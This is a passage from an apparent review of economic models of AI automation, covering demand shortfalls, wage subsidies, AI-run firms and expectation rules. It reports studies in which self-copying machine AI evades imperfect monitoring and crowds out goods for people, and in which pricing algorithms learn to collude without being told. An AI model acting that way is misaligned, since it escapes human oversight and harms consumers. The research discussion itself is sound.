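Imas argues that people keep finding new things to buy, such as air conditioning and foreign travel, and that AI could add life extension or virtual worlds. New products would also give owners something to invest in. In a second version of his example, without new products, investment would have to rise from 15 to more than 50 per cent of output. If interest rates can't fall far enough to raise investment that much, output drops to about 37. He thinks it unlikely that almost all work would disappear while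 owners wanted nothing new and governments did nothing.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, studies how quickly such a slump could develop. The core of this stress test is an equation for the labour share:

change in labour share = new human tasks − direct replacement by AI − 0.30 × shortfall in sales

The last term represents the spiral, because firms with disappointing sales automate faster to protect their profits. If new tasks appear quickly enough, the labour share holds steady. If AI replaces workers somewhat faster than new tasks can offset, the labour share settles at a lower level. Above a threshold rate of AI progress, it collapses towards zero.

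Chen drew the parameters at random 2,000 times. With the median parameters from these draws, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but about 14 per cent of the draws produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30 per cent. That share depends on the ranges Chen drew from, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

Two features of the model make the danger hard to judge. Chen's spending formula forces the two propensities to add up to one, so owners spend only 15 per cent of their income. Chen acknowledges that a more realistic 35 per cent would weaken the spiral. The threshold is also inconsistent with the simulations. With the published parameters, the formula gives a threshold of about 44 per cent annual growth in AI capability without new human tasks, and a higher one with them. Yet Chen presents a scenario with 40 per cent growth as an example of explosive collapse.

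The stress test is more useful on debt. The top fifth of American earners account for an estimated 47 to 65 per cent of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI could take over. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is one and a half times their debt payments has about a 2 per cent chance of defaulting each year, and a permanent 20 per cent pay cut raises that to 18 per cent. Agent-based models with banks are well suited to representing this effect, because they can record which household owes money to which bank.

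There is little evidence that the spiral has begun. Chen compared 22 groups of occupations and found that wages in the groups more exposed to AI grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023. But wages in those groups were already growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI was in wide use, and the change between the two periods was not statistically significant.

### What central banks and wage subsidies can do

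Interest rates partly determine whether savings turn into investment, and the two closures leave them out. Fornaro and Wolf show in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026) that the same automation can cause a slump or a boom depending on what the central bank does. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners save partly because they value wealth for its own sake.

Suppose the central bank holds the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, at its old level. Owners' total income then ends up unchanged, and the whole loss falls on workers:

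new output / old output = old capital share / new capital share

In Fornaro and Wolf's example, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 43 per cent. Output eventually falls by 7 per cent, whereas with full employment it would have risen by 10 per cent. They do not apply their formula to near-total automation, but with a capital share of 95 per cent it would put output at 42 per cent of its old level.

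If the central bank keeps everyone in work instead, the economy booms. Investment drives the boom at first, and workers' consumption falls before eventually rising above its starting level. This policy can cause high inflation even while productivity grows fast. Automation reduces the demand for workers, so real wages have to fall for everyone to keep a job, and because employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise. Later, when the investment boom ends, weak consumption may call for an interest rate below zero, which the central bank can't set.

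Fornaro and Wolf propose subsidising wages with a tax on owners. This lowers firms' costs, which holds down inflation, and gives workers more to spend. Workers' share of income becomes:

(1 − capital share) / (1 − subsidy rate)

When capital receives 43 per cent of income, a 10 per cent wage subsidy raises workers' share from 57 to 63 per cent. When capital receives 95 per cent, even a 50 per cent subsidy raises workers' share only from 5 to 10 per cent. Wage subsidies could help during partial automation but would do little once wages had almost disappeared.

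An agent-based model could include these policies only if interest rates affected somebody's decisions. In Wossnig's model, households spend fixed fractions of their income, so lower interest rates could affect spending only through investment. But investment is a residual in that model, so a central bank could not influence it by changing rates either.

### When output falls for other reasons

Automation could also lower output without leaving any goods unsold. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) describes an economy where one firm employs all the workers and uses all the machinery, fixed at 50 units. An old technique needs people and machines, and a new one needs only machines. Nobody will work for a wage below 2.

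With Barkan's parameters, the firm makes about 95 units of output using the old technique, of which workers receive about 43. Once AI lets each unit of machinery make 1.2 units of output by itself, the firm can make 60 without staff. Output falls by more than a third, but the amount left for the owners rises from about 52 to 60. Output passes its old level when each unit of machinery makes about 1.9 units.

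Output falls mainly because people stop working when wages are too low to be worth it. Barkan attributes the fall to the lack of competition, but with these parameters competing firms would dismiss everyone too. Machinery can earn 1.2 per unit without workers, so a firm that hired someone would need to earn at least that much on the machinery they used. After subtracting that return, a worker would add only about 1.9 to output, less than the lowest wage anyone accepts.

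Transfers would not restore this lost output, since the firm already sells everything it makes. A basic income could even make output fall sooner, because in Barkan's formula people with another source of income ask for higher wages.

Too little saving is another possible cause. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages for old age, and those savings pay for the economy's machines. Better software eventually lowers wages, so the young save less and the stock of machines shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rose by 7.8 per cent and then fell to 4.2 per cent below its starting level, and the capital stock fell by 65 per cent. With a higher saving rate, the same technology made people permanently better off.

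Weak demand and scarce capital need conflicting remedies, because money should go to people who will spend it in the first case and to people who will save it in the second. An agent-based model should therefore report enough besides total output to identify the problem. Unsold goods and idle machines would point to weak demand, whereas scarce machines with high returns would point to weak saving. If people turned down jobs while machines ran at full capacity, the problem would be labour supply.

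### What could replace wage spending

The usual reply to fears of collapsing demand is that owners will invest what they don't consume, but that depends on what machines earn. In the fully automated economy with three dollars of machinery per dollar of output and 5 per cent depreciation, machines earn about 28 per cent a year after depreciation. Owners would have a strong reason to invest in more of them, and orders for machines would replace the lost consumer spending. In Wossnig's mature economy, shares in domestic firms have a negative return, so the reply fails. The returns differ because the last tasks that still need people limit what extra machines can earn. A model can therefore have a serious demand problem at 95 per cent automation but none at 100 per cent.

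Transfers can also keep output from falling. In the two-closure example, moving one unit of income from an owner to a former worker raises consumption by 0.5, the difference between their propensities to consume. If other spending stays at 35, keeping output at 100 requires transfers of 55, equal to the wages workers lost. If investment raises other spending to 50, transfers of 25 are enough.

Transfers also have to arrive in time. In Chen's simulations with AI capability growing by 20 per cent a year, transfers of 10 per cent of output introduced after six months kept the labour share above 40 per cent. Transfers of 3 per cent introduced after more than two years did not prevent a fall of over 40 per cent. Chen estimates that new transfer programmes take one to three years to introduce, so existing unemployment insurance would have to cover the first part of a fast transition.

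Former workers could also receive the money as owners. To collect 55 of the 95 that goes to capital in the example, they would need to own about 58 per cent of the capital. Imas favours a national investment fund that pays dividends to all citizens, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does. He would not let people sell their stakes, because anyone who did would be left with neither wages nor dividends. Such a fund might help with both shortages, since it gives households money to spend and keeps the capital invested. It would help less if the most profitable assets belonged to foreign companies, or to AI systems that spent money for their own purposes.

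Wossnig's spending rule is unsuited to testing this proposal to share out ownership of the machines. It applies a propensity to consume of 0.85 to wages and 0.35 to income from capital, whoever receives it. A former worker living entirely on dividends would therefore save most of them. A modeller could instead base spending on each household's total income and wealth. Sharing out the machines would then raise demand in the simulation, by an amount that depends on how poor the new owners were.

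## AI systems as firms, buyers and owners

A former worker who lives on dividends is still a human shareholder, but AI systems could also run companies, hold money and buy things themselves. Most of the models discussed so far don't include AI systems in these roles.

The term "AI agent" has two meanings in this field. Some researchers use language models to imitate people inside a simulation. For example, a language model is given a household's income, its savings and current prices, and its output determines what the household buys. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for building simulated economies from such agents. The households still eat and work, so this is a new way to simulate an economy of people. In the other meaning, AI systems are part of the economy under study. An AI system might run a haulage company and reinvest its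 profits, and a modeller could represent it with a few fixed rules and no language model. This section covers only AI agents in this second sense.

### What economists usually leave unstated

Some assumptions hold so reliably among people that economists seldom mention them. Critics of economic work on advanced AI argue that at least six of these assumptions could fail.

| Usual assumption | How AI could break it |
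|---|---|
| Only people consume | AI systems with money and goals of their own might spend on those goals |
| People's preferences are fairly stable | Much more capable AI might change what people want, as parents shape the wishes of a five-year-old |
| Sellers and workers are separate individuals | Operators can copy an AI system, merge the copies or run thousands at once |
| Firms stop growing when they become too hard to manage | AI could make both management and dealing with outside suppliers cheaper, so firms might grow or break up |
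| Property is secure | Ownership is often an entry in a database that the state enforces, so it depends on who holds power |
| Capital consists of things, and labour comes from people | A firm can buy an AI system as it buys a machine, but the system learns and makes decisions as a worker does |

The division into hardware and software gets round the last problem in a production function, but doesn't settle who receives the income.

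The critics calculate that if a forecast relies on ten such assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6 per cent of cases. This treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that one wrong assumption ruins the forecast, which is too harsh on most models. A forecast of total output, for example, may still be accurate even if the model is wrong about who owns the factories.

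Defenders of the standard models similarly argue that predictions of fast growth and a shrinking labour share could hold even if AI systems became consumers, because a robot factory adds to output whoever owns it. Most AI purchases might also be investment, since a system that buys chips to do more work is acting like a firm. AI systems could also manage money for human owners, which requires only that they hand over the returns.

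The last reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose a philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AI systems in charge and tells them to reinvest everything it earns. The systems do what the founder asked, yet no person receives the income. If many founders did this, people could own a shrinking share of the economy even though every AI system followed its instructions. The replies therefore defend forecasts of total output much better than forecasts of who can buy it. Tracking income and spending is a main reason to use an agent-based model, so modelers need to state these assumptions.

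### An economy that also produces for machines

Anton Korinek proposed a way to drop the first assumption long before the current debate. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines alike. Both supply work, and both absorb resources that maintain them, improve them or increase their number. All output goes to one or the other:

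output = resources absorbed by people + resources absorbed by machines

In his simplest example, production also needs a fixed resource such as land or energy:

output = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α)

T is the fixed resource and α is its share of income. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m measure how productive they are. At first, machines aren't worth their upkeep. Korinek's condition implies that if α is one third, machines become worth their upkeep once their productivity per unit of upkeep is 1.5 times that of people.

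Who gains then depends on who owns the fixed resource. If people own it, they receive all the rent and machines receive only their upkeep. Korinek notes that one can describe the machines in this economy either as people's property or as free but with no money to spare. A law that let AI systems own property would therefore change little by itself. If machines own the resource, they can produce solely for one another. Korinek concludes that an economy does not need people to provide demand.

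His model also implies that if machines keep becoming more productive, the human population eventually shrinks towards zero unless one of three conditions holds: machines never receive more than their upkeep, they have no use for the resources that human goods require, or human labour remains essential for something they need. Population in this model depends on available resources, as in Thomas Malthus's theory, so the result concerns long-run competition for land and energy and is not a population forecast. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) suggests guaranteeing people a subsistence income or reserving some property rights for them.

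### When AI spending is final demand

Korinek observes that one can view the resources a machine absorbs as either consumption or investment. An agent-based model has to choose, because it adds up final demand, the spending on goods that firms do not use up in making other goods. A modeller could classify each AI purchase by asking these questions in order:

1. Did a person request it for their own use? Then it is household consumption, even if software placed the order.
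2. Does the AI system use it up in making something to sell? Then it is a cost of production and does not count as final demand.
3. Will it help production in later periods? Then it is investment, which does count.
4. Does none of these apply? Then it is consumption by the AI system, which also counts.

Measured output depends on whether the modeller treats an AI system's purchases as costs of production or as its own consumption, even though the underlying economy is the same. Suppose an AI-run firm buys electricity for 10 and sells services to households for 100. Final output is 100 if the electricity is a cost of production, but 110 if it is the AI system's own consumption, which is how statisticians treat a worker's food.

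The fourth category could stay empty for a long time. An AI system might buy chips only to earn money to buy more chips, and all of that spending would count as investment under these rules. AI-run firms that reinvested everything could provide the extra investment that an economy with very low wages needs to avoid a slump. The economy would run at full capacity while producing less and less for people, so a model with AI buyers should report human consumption separately from total output.

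### The accounts of an AI-run firm

To include an AI-run firm, a modeller must give it a balance sheet and an owner. Suppose the firm begins the year with chips worth 80, bank deposits of 20 and a loan of 40. Its equity, which is what the owner would have left if the firm repaid the loan, is 60. It sells services for 100 and spends 70 on electricity, interest and replacing worn-out chips, which leaves a profit of 30. The table shows the end of the year under three arrangements. Households spend 35% of their income from capital, as in Wossnig's model.

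| | People own it and receive the profit | People own it, but its AI manager reinvests | An AI system owns it and reinvests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 80 | 110 | 110 |
| Deposits | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Loan | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| **Equity** | **60** | **90** | **90** |
| Households' shares in the firm | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| Households' new deposits | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Households' spending from the profit | 10.5 | 0 | 0 |
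| Spending on extra chips | 0 | 30 | 30 |

More of the profit is spent when the firm reinvests it than when it pays dividends, because households save most of their dividends. If the AI system kept the 30 as deposits, it would spend none of it, and other firms would lose sales.

The last two columns differ only in who holds the shares. A model that tracked output, investment and wages but not ownership could not distinguish them. That difference matters only if people can sell their shares or make the manager pay dividends. Korinek describes large technology companies as early examples of this problem, because they accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited control. A model should therefore record both who owns the firm and how much of its profit the owners can withdraw.

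A stock-flow consistent model needs a new type of owner for the last column. Without one, equity of 90 belongs to nobody and the accounts don't add up. Assigning the shares to households would balance the accounts, but it would leave AI ownership out of the model.

The law will partly determine which column is realistic. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two options. Governments could require a person or company to register each AI agent and answer for its actions, or they could make AI agents legal persons, as corporations are, with assets that a court can seize. Suppose the firm in the last column causes damage of 150. It has assets of 130 and already owes the bank 40, so the victims and the bank together lose 60. Under the registration rule, the registered owner might have to pay the 60, although Hadfield and Koh point out that courts rarely hold people liable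 for actions they could neither foresee nor control.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further, proposing AI agents that hold their own cryptographic wallets and identities independent of any human operator. A modeller could adopt this as a rule, but the paper is a design for such an economy and gives no evidence of how the agents would behave.

### Starting a firm by making a copy

In Terry-Doyle and Barrett's model, one new firm replaces each bankrupt one. An AI-run firm could instead copy itself whenever another copy would earn more than the cost of its compute.

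Suppose customers spend 1,200 a month on a service, which the copies share equally, and compute for each copy costs 5. With 100 copies, each takes in 12 and makes a profit of 7. If anyone can make more, copying continues until there are 240 and each only covers its costs. If there are only enough chips for 150, each copy takes in 8, and competition for chips pushes their rental price up from 5 to 8. Chip owners then receive 450 a month more for the same chips, and the AI-run firms again make no profit. The chips are a form of Korinek's fixed resource, and whoever owns the scarce input collects the gains unless a developer can restrict copying and charge for it.

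Copying also weakens a common argument that people would keep their jobs. According to the theory of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some work to others, because their time is limited. But a firm that can start another copy of an AI system doesn't have to choose between two tasks, so it would compare a person's wage with the cost of the extra compute.

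The best-known attempt to quantify the effects of AI workers that can multiply comes from the American research organisation RAND. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", it can also replace them:

effective labour = people + ω × AI workers

AI workers = χ × compute

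Here ω is the amount of work an AI worker does compared with a person, and χ is the number of AI workers that one unit of compute supports. Over 1,000 runs with different parameters, growth averaged 5.8 per cent a year in Agent World and 2.0 per cent in Tool World. The average gap was 3.8 percentage points and the median gap was 2.6.

By 2045, Agent World's output was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's. A lead of 2.6 percentage points in annual growth would make it only about 1.7 times as large after twenty years. A minority of runs with explosive growth must therefore account for much of the difference, so the average is a poor guide to a typical run. Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of runs.

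The result depends most on χ, which Sytsma varied by a factor of 1,000 and called highly speculative, with no direct evidence. The model represents copying with a formula that raises χ as compute gets cheaper. If compute prices fall by 15 per cent a year, χ ends up between 1.4 and 26 times its starting value, depending on a parameter that the report labels pure speculation.

Agent World is an aggregate growth model whose AI workers have no accounts, buy nothing and own nothing. Sytsma acknowledges that treating their output as a benefit to people would be wrong if the returns went mainly to AI systems. An agent-based model could use the same link between compute and the number of AI workers, but would have to replace the copying formula with decisions by firms that pay for chips.

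### Copies that favour more copies

If AI systems help decide what to produce, small differences between them could matter more than their number. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy where each firm owns one machine and buys electricity for it. The AI in each machine divides the machine's output between goods for people and new machines that contain the same AI. If each machine makes exactly one replacement, the number of machines stays constant and the rest of the output goes to people.

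Now a small error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one replacement. If buyers could see exactly how the machine's AI worked, they would pay less for the machine, firms would use it less, and it would disappear. But Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers have only an imperfect signal of its performance, however accurate, the only stable outcome is for machines to make only machines and humans to consume nothing.

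Smaller errors are harder to detect. Suppose faulty machines have a growth advantage of d per generation, while the market slows their growth by 50 × d². At d = 0.1, the market slows them by 0.5, which is more than their advantage, so the fault dies out. At d = 0.01, it slows them by only 0.005, which is less than their advantage, so the fault spreads. Monitoring a hundred times as effective would stop both faults, but not one with d below 0.0002.

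The theorem leaves out how long a fault takes to spread and what could happen in the meantime. In this invented example, a fault that begins in one machine in a million, with a net advantage of 0.5 per cent per generation, needs about 2,770 generations to reach half of all machines. Further errors could speed this up, but people might also notice the falling supply of consumer goods and change the rules. An agent-based model could represent both possibilities. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests also including costs that rise as machines multiply and a wider choice of contracts between people and machines. Rising costs would make it harder for self-promoting machines to keep reproducing.

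### AI that shops for people

AI systems might do most of the shopping long before they own anything. Unlike the households in Terry-Doyle and Barrett's model, an AI shopper could compare every firm. This would strengthen price competition and make it harder for large firms to win customers just by being easy to find.

An AI shopper may misjudge what its user wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" of people search for suitable partners. The clones can compare an unlimited number of candidates but represent their users imperfectly. When people differ in enough ways, someone does better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on a clone's search. An AI shopper's wide search is most useful for simple goods such as petrol, where there is little to misunderstand.

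The effect on prices depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose 1,000 AI shoppers each misjudge a product's value by $10. If their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they mostly cancel, and the average error is typically about $0.30. If the shoppers all run the same AI model and make the same mistake, the average error is $10, and the price will mislead every firm that uses it to plan production. An agent-based model can represent this by recording which AI model each household uses.

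A model could also let AI shoppers change what people want. Each household might have a preferred mix of goods that moves a little towards whatever its AI recommends. The rule is easy to write, but nobody knows how large the movement should be. It also makes welfare hard to judge, because a household that learns to want what an AI company sells would appear satisfied.

People might still insist on approving decisions. Lalmohammed (2025), in *Welfare Modeling with AI as Economic Agents*, simulates 100 people and 500 AI agents for 150 periods. In each period, people meet AI agents at random and approve or reject what they produce. The benefit of a meeting to the person is:

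benefit = trust × reliability − risk aversion × perceived risk − effort

Effort is higher when the AI is complex and lower when the person has more expertise and time. Averaged over the starting ranges, trust times reliability is 0.75 and effort is about 0.89, so the average benefit of a meeting is negative at first, even if people perceive no risk. Welfare then rises, but the rules largely guarantee this because each approval increases both the person's trust and the AI agent's reliability.

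Lalmohammed's simulation contains no AI systems that act as independent buyers or owners, despite the paper's title. Its AI agents need human approval for every economic decision, and it has no firms, money or property. Lalmohammed drew the parameters from assumed ranges because their true distribution is unknown. An agent-based macroeconomic model could use the approval step, for instance by limiting how many purchases a person can check in a day. AI shoppers would then be slower but perhaps safer, and the modeller could test what happens when people stop checking.

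### Money and rules among AI agents

AI agents may also trade mainly with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call such a network of markets a "sandbox economy". They classify these economies by whether they emerge by accident or by design, and by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. They expect an accidental and highly permeable one by default. A crash among fast-trading AI agents could then spread to people's savings, much as automated trading contributed to the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

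One proposal from Tomašev and colleagues is a separate currency for AI agents. If two people's assistants are trying to book the same holiday flat, one could give way in return for a payment to spend on a request its user cares about more. To keep this fair, every user could start with the same amount. Tomašev and colleagues concede that equal budgets might not be enough, since more capable assistants would still bid better.

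The paper has no simulation, but an agent-based model could test its proposal. A stock-flow consistent version would need an institution that issues the currency and a rule for exchanging it for ordinary money. The modeller could then vary how much users may exchange each day and see whether a tighter limit contains a crash or merely stops AI agents from doing useful business.

Some evidence comes from a very small working system. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, studied AITRAP, a platform where 22 AI agents earn credits by adding steps to chains of reasoning. The agents produced about 96,000 steps in nine days in October 2026. The platform announced a tenfold reward for extending long chains, but the software paid a bonus of 180 credits only if four conditions held and another agent then built on the new step.

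Only 36 of the 354 steps that met the four conditions earned the bonus. A simulation that paid it whenever those conditions held would have paid 63,720 credits instead of 6,480. Even under the fuller rule, 17 steps that seemed to qualify received no bonus. A modeller who wants to copy a real agent economy should therefore work from its payment records rather than its published rules.

The study also shows how hard it is to count AI agents. After two changes to the rules, the four most active agents' share of activity fell from 97.2 to 49.4 per cent, but the second figure is 56.7 per cent if some of the 22 agents are the same participant. The same problem would arise in measuring market concentration in a macroeconomic model, since a thousand copies of an agent could be a thousand competitors or one monopolist.

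The first author created the platform, and much of the data is no longer available, so the percentages deserve some caution. The two rule changes came only two days apart, and Lei and Lei don't claim that either caused the fall in concentration. The agents didn't run firms or produce ordinary goods, so the study can't show how AI owners would invest.

### Which rules have evidence behind them

The accounting is the easiest part to model because agent-based models already give each firm a balance sheet. Adding an AI owner, a register of who can withdraw profits and a market for compute would take programming but no new theory. Modelling the copying of AI systems is almost as easy if the modeller knows what a copy costs to run. Current prices for compute and AI services are a starting point for estimating this cost, although the amount of AI labour a given chip supports is changing quickly.

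Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and cite real-world evidence from German petrol stations after 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms try too few alternatives while learning. In one study, forcing them to try more brought prices closer to the competitive level. A modeller could therefore justify pricing rules with or without collusion, depending on how developers train the systems.

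AI's effect on firm size is more speculative. Hadfield and Koh argue that slow communication and workers' dislike of effort limit the size of human-run firms but need not limit AI-run ones. They describe a model in which falling management costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few giants. An agent-based model could easily include mergers, but there are no data yet on how large AI-run firms could grow.

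The weakest evidence concerns what AI owners would do with their money. Some experiments found that language models choose consistently, as textbook consumers do, while others cast doubt on whether their preferences are stable. Hadfield and Koh also cite tests in which almost all the models did barely better than guessing at profit-maximisation problems. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so a simulated AI firm built to make the same mistakes would already need rewriting.

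New experiments with language models could help. A model that plays an AI-run firm in a simulation may be the same system that would run a real one, whereas a model that plays a human shopper only imitates a person. Hadfield and Koh point out that such experiments are cheap to repeat and can use stakes like those in real markets. But the results would apply to the systems tested, and most of the AI systems in a twenty-year simulation do not exist yet.

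## Expectations and adjustment speeds under rapid change

The rules for human households and firms are also less reliable under rapid change. In most agent-based models, agents forecast from the recent past, which economists call adaptive expectations. Each period, they move their prices, wages and staff numbers part of the way towards a target. Modellers chose the speed of these adjustments for economies that grow by about 2 per cent a year. In a fast transition, the same speeds can strongly affect how deep a simulated slump becomes.

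### CrashLab's speeds

New Consensus has published the speeds at which CrashLab firms adjust.

| What the firm changes | Limit per month | Limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 3% of the gap to its target | 31% of the gap |
| Staff, when firing | 25% cut | 97% cut |
| Staff, when hiring | 15% rise | More than fivefold rise |
| Posted wage, upwards | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Posted wage, downwards | 0.15% | 1.8% |

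A price that adjusts at 3 per cent a month takes about 23 months to move halfway to its target. Halving a wage would take more than 38 years. In contrast, a firm with 1,000 employees can shrink to 32 within a year, and would then need just over two years of hiring at the maximum rate to recover.

In the earlier example, a CrashLab worker earned 3,000 a month and made 100 units, which sold for 36 each. Suppose productivity suddenly doubles and the firm expects to sell as much as before. Its target price drops to 18, and it needs only half its staff. It can dismiss the rest within three months, but by then its price has fallen only to about 34.40. At that price, the remaining workers' wages buy 52 per cent of what the whole staff's wages bought before. After a year, they buy 59 per cent. If the price fell all the way to 18, they would buy as much as the whole staff's wages did.

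Much of the missing money stays in the firm's account, because CrashLab firms pay out at most half their profits as dividends. Part of the fall in demand therefore comes from the 3 per cent setting. If firms closed half the price gap each month, the price would be 20.25 after three months, and the remaining wages would buy 89 per cent of the original amount.

New Consensus deliberately makes prices adjust slowly to prevent deflationary spirals when productivity rises. Falling prices do make it harder for firms to repay debts that are fixed in money terms, so a modeller who only sped up price adjustment might replace a slump caused by lost wages with one caused by bankruptcies. But the need for a stable simulation isn't evidence of how quickly firms would cut prices after a huge fall in costs. New Consensus acknowledges that many of its parameters lack evidence from individual behaviour.

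The speeds also fit poorly with New Consensus' own timeline. CrashLab's *Policy Laboratory* puts the start of the demand spiral in years five to seven, after AI has replaced a quarter of all workers. Under these rules, a fall in sales can cause further layoffs within a month or two, so the spiral would probably start much sooner.

A difference between hiring and firing speeds can be enough to cause mass unemployment. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013) built a very simple economy without technical change in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*. Firms that sell out raise production by a fraction of the shortfall, and firms with unsold goods cut it by a fraction of the excess. As hiring becomes slower relative to firing, unemployment stays low up to a threshold and then jumps. In the larger model they started from, higher interest rates had the same effect, because indebted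 firms could no longer afford to hire. With one set of parameters, almost everyone lost their job once the base interest rate passed 2.1 per cent.

CrashLab firms also hire more slowly than they fire, though unemployment benefits and public jobs may keep the simulated economy away from such a threshold. Gualdi and colleagues stress that their results are about models and may not apply to real economies, but the results are relevant to CrashLab because it is also a model. If a simulated economy collapses, rerunning the simulation with firms that can hire as fast as they fire would show whether the collapse depends on slower hiring.

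### Forecasts that lag behind

Suppose the economy's growth rate doubles every year, from 2 per cent to 4, 8, 16 and then 32. An agent who expects last year's rate to continue forecasts 2 per cent when the economy grows by 4, and 16 per cent when it grows by 32. The forecast is always half the actual rate, however many years of experience the agent has. An agent who moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest rate each year ends up expecting a third of the actual rate.

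Slightly more sophisticated rules have the same problem. Many models, including *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), use autoregressive forecasts, which predict the next value from the latest one. A rule estimated on data from a stable economy usually pulls each forecast back towards the old average.

Forecasts can fail even when growth is steady. The firms in Terry-Doyle and Barrett's model average their past demand, so they expect too few sales when demand is growing. If a firm moves its forecast halfway towards actual demand each quarter, the forecast is 1 per cent too low when demand grows by 2 per cent a year, 7 per cent too low at 15 per cent growth, and 27 per cent too low when demand doubles annually. Firms would keep running out of goods, raising prices and ordering too few machines. The simulation would show shortages and inflation that a slightly better forecasting rule might have avoided.

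Some of these mistakes are realistic. If growth fell from 32 per cent to 2 per cent, firms that expected another year of 32 per cent would build far too many factories, as investors have done in past booms. It is hard for a modeller to keep the errors that people would plausibly make while removing those that any accountant would notice after a year or two.

### What perfect foresight leaves out

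The opposite assumption is perfect foresight, which GATE's planner has. Investors who knew the future would never build too many factories or lend to a firm that was going to fail, so a model that assumes such investors exaggerates how smoothly an economy can expand.

Many mainstream models make the weaker assumption of rational expectations. Their agents can't foresee particular shocks, but they know the correct probability of every outcome in the model. Moll (2025) argues in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* that this is implausible when households differ. Interest rates then depend on how much wealth every household holds, so someone deciding on a mortgage would have to forecast the distribution of wealth across the whole economy. Economists struggle to solve that problem even with powerful computers.

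Moll proposes that simulated people should forecast prices directly, as real people do. He would still assume that they make the best choice given their forecasts and that markets clear. Agent-based models typically drop both assumptions. His argument therefore supports these models' use of simple forecasts, but not necessarily their use of fixed fractions to adjust prices and staff.

### The Lucas critique

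The best-known objection to fixed rules comes from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists used to predict the effects of new policies from estimates of how people had behaved in the past. Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so those estimates can fail just when a government relies on them. The same problem arises with any large change in people's circumstances.

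In CrashLab, for example, an employed person who has been in a job for more than three months has a 10 per cent chance each month of comparing it with offers from three other firms. If the best offer pays over 10 per cent more, the person quits. New Consensus chose that pay threshold to produce normal staff turnover of 2 to 3 per cent. In an economy where a quarter of workers lose their jobs within five years, many people would probably turn down a modest raise from an unfamiliar employer. They might also save more in case they were next, but CrashLab households don't respond in either way.

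The problem is especially serious when users test policies, which is CrashLab's main purpose. If a government announced a basic income that would begin in a year, some households would spend more straight away. CrashLab households base their spending on current income and savings, so they would not respond until the first payment arrived.

Defenders of simple rules reply that nobody can calculate the best response to an economy that has never existed. Gualdi and colleagues call the standard assumption that firms maximise profit over an infinite future unrealistic and unmanageable. Moll points out that even the best statisticians would struggle to predict prices in unfamiliar situations, such as the Covid pandemic. He also cites experiments in which people's beliefs were further from rational ones in new situations than in familiar ones.

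People disagree about AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 10,980 American adults, in which 52 per cent expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. About 30 per cent thought AI would save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 per cent thought it would at least halve the time. A model with rational expectations would give all these people the same forecast. CrashLab also leaves out most of this disagreement, because its agents all use similar forecasting rules.

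The defence therefore supports simple rules in general, but not any particular rule or adjustment speed. People facing deep uncertainty may well use rules of thumb, but they will probably change them after repeated mistakes. Moll suggests a sensible standard, which is that simulated people's beliefs should roughly match what happens in stable times, and should respond to events, especially changes in policy, even in unfamiliar times. Adaptive expectations usually meet the first condition, but they meet the second only after a delay, which may be too long in a fast transition.

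### Job searches and sticky wages

Two recent models, neither agent-based, help show how much adjustment speeds matter. Korinek and colleagues simulate the American economy month by month until 2030. They divide workers into those in cognitive occupations, including management, office and sales jobs, and those in all other occupations. The first group makes up 62 per cent of workers, and in the model AI directly affects only this group. AI takes over some cognitive tasks and helps people with others. Displaced workers then look for jobs in both groups.

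When workers look for jobs in the other group, each unit of search effort counts for only 17 per cent as much as it would in their own group in normal times. This falls to 8 per cent in the substantial scenario and 4 per cent in the extreme one. Growing occupations also create jobs gradually, each month advertising vacancies for between a tenth and a half of the workers they lack. The table shows the economy at the start of 2030.

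| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
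| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

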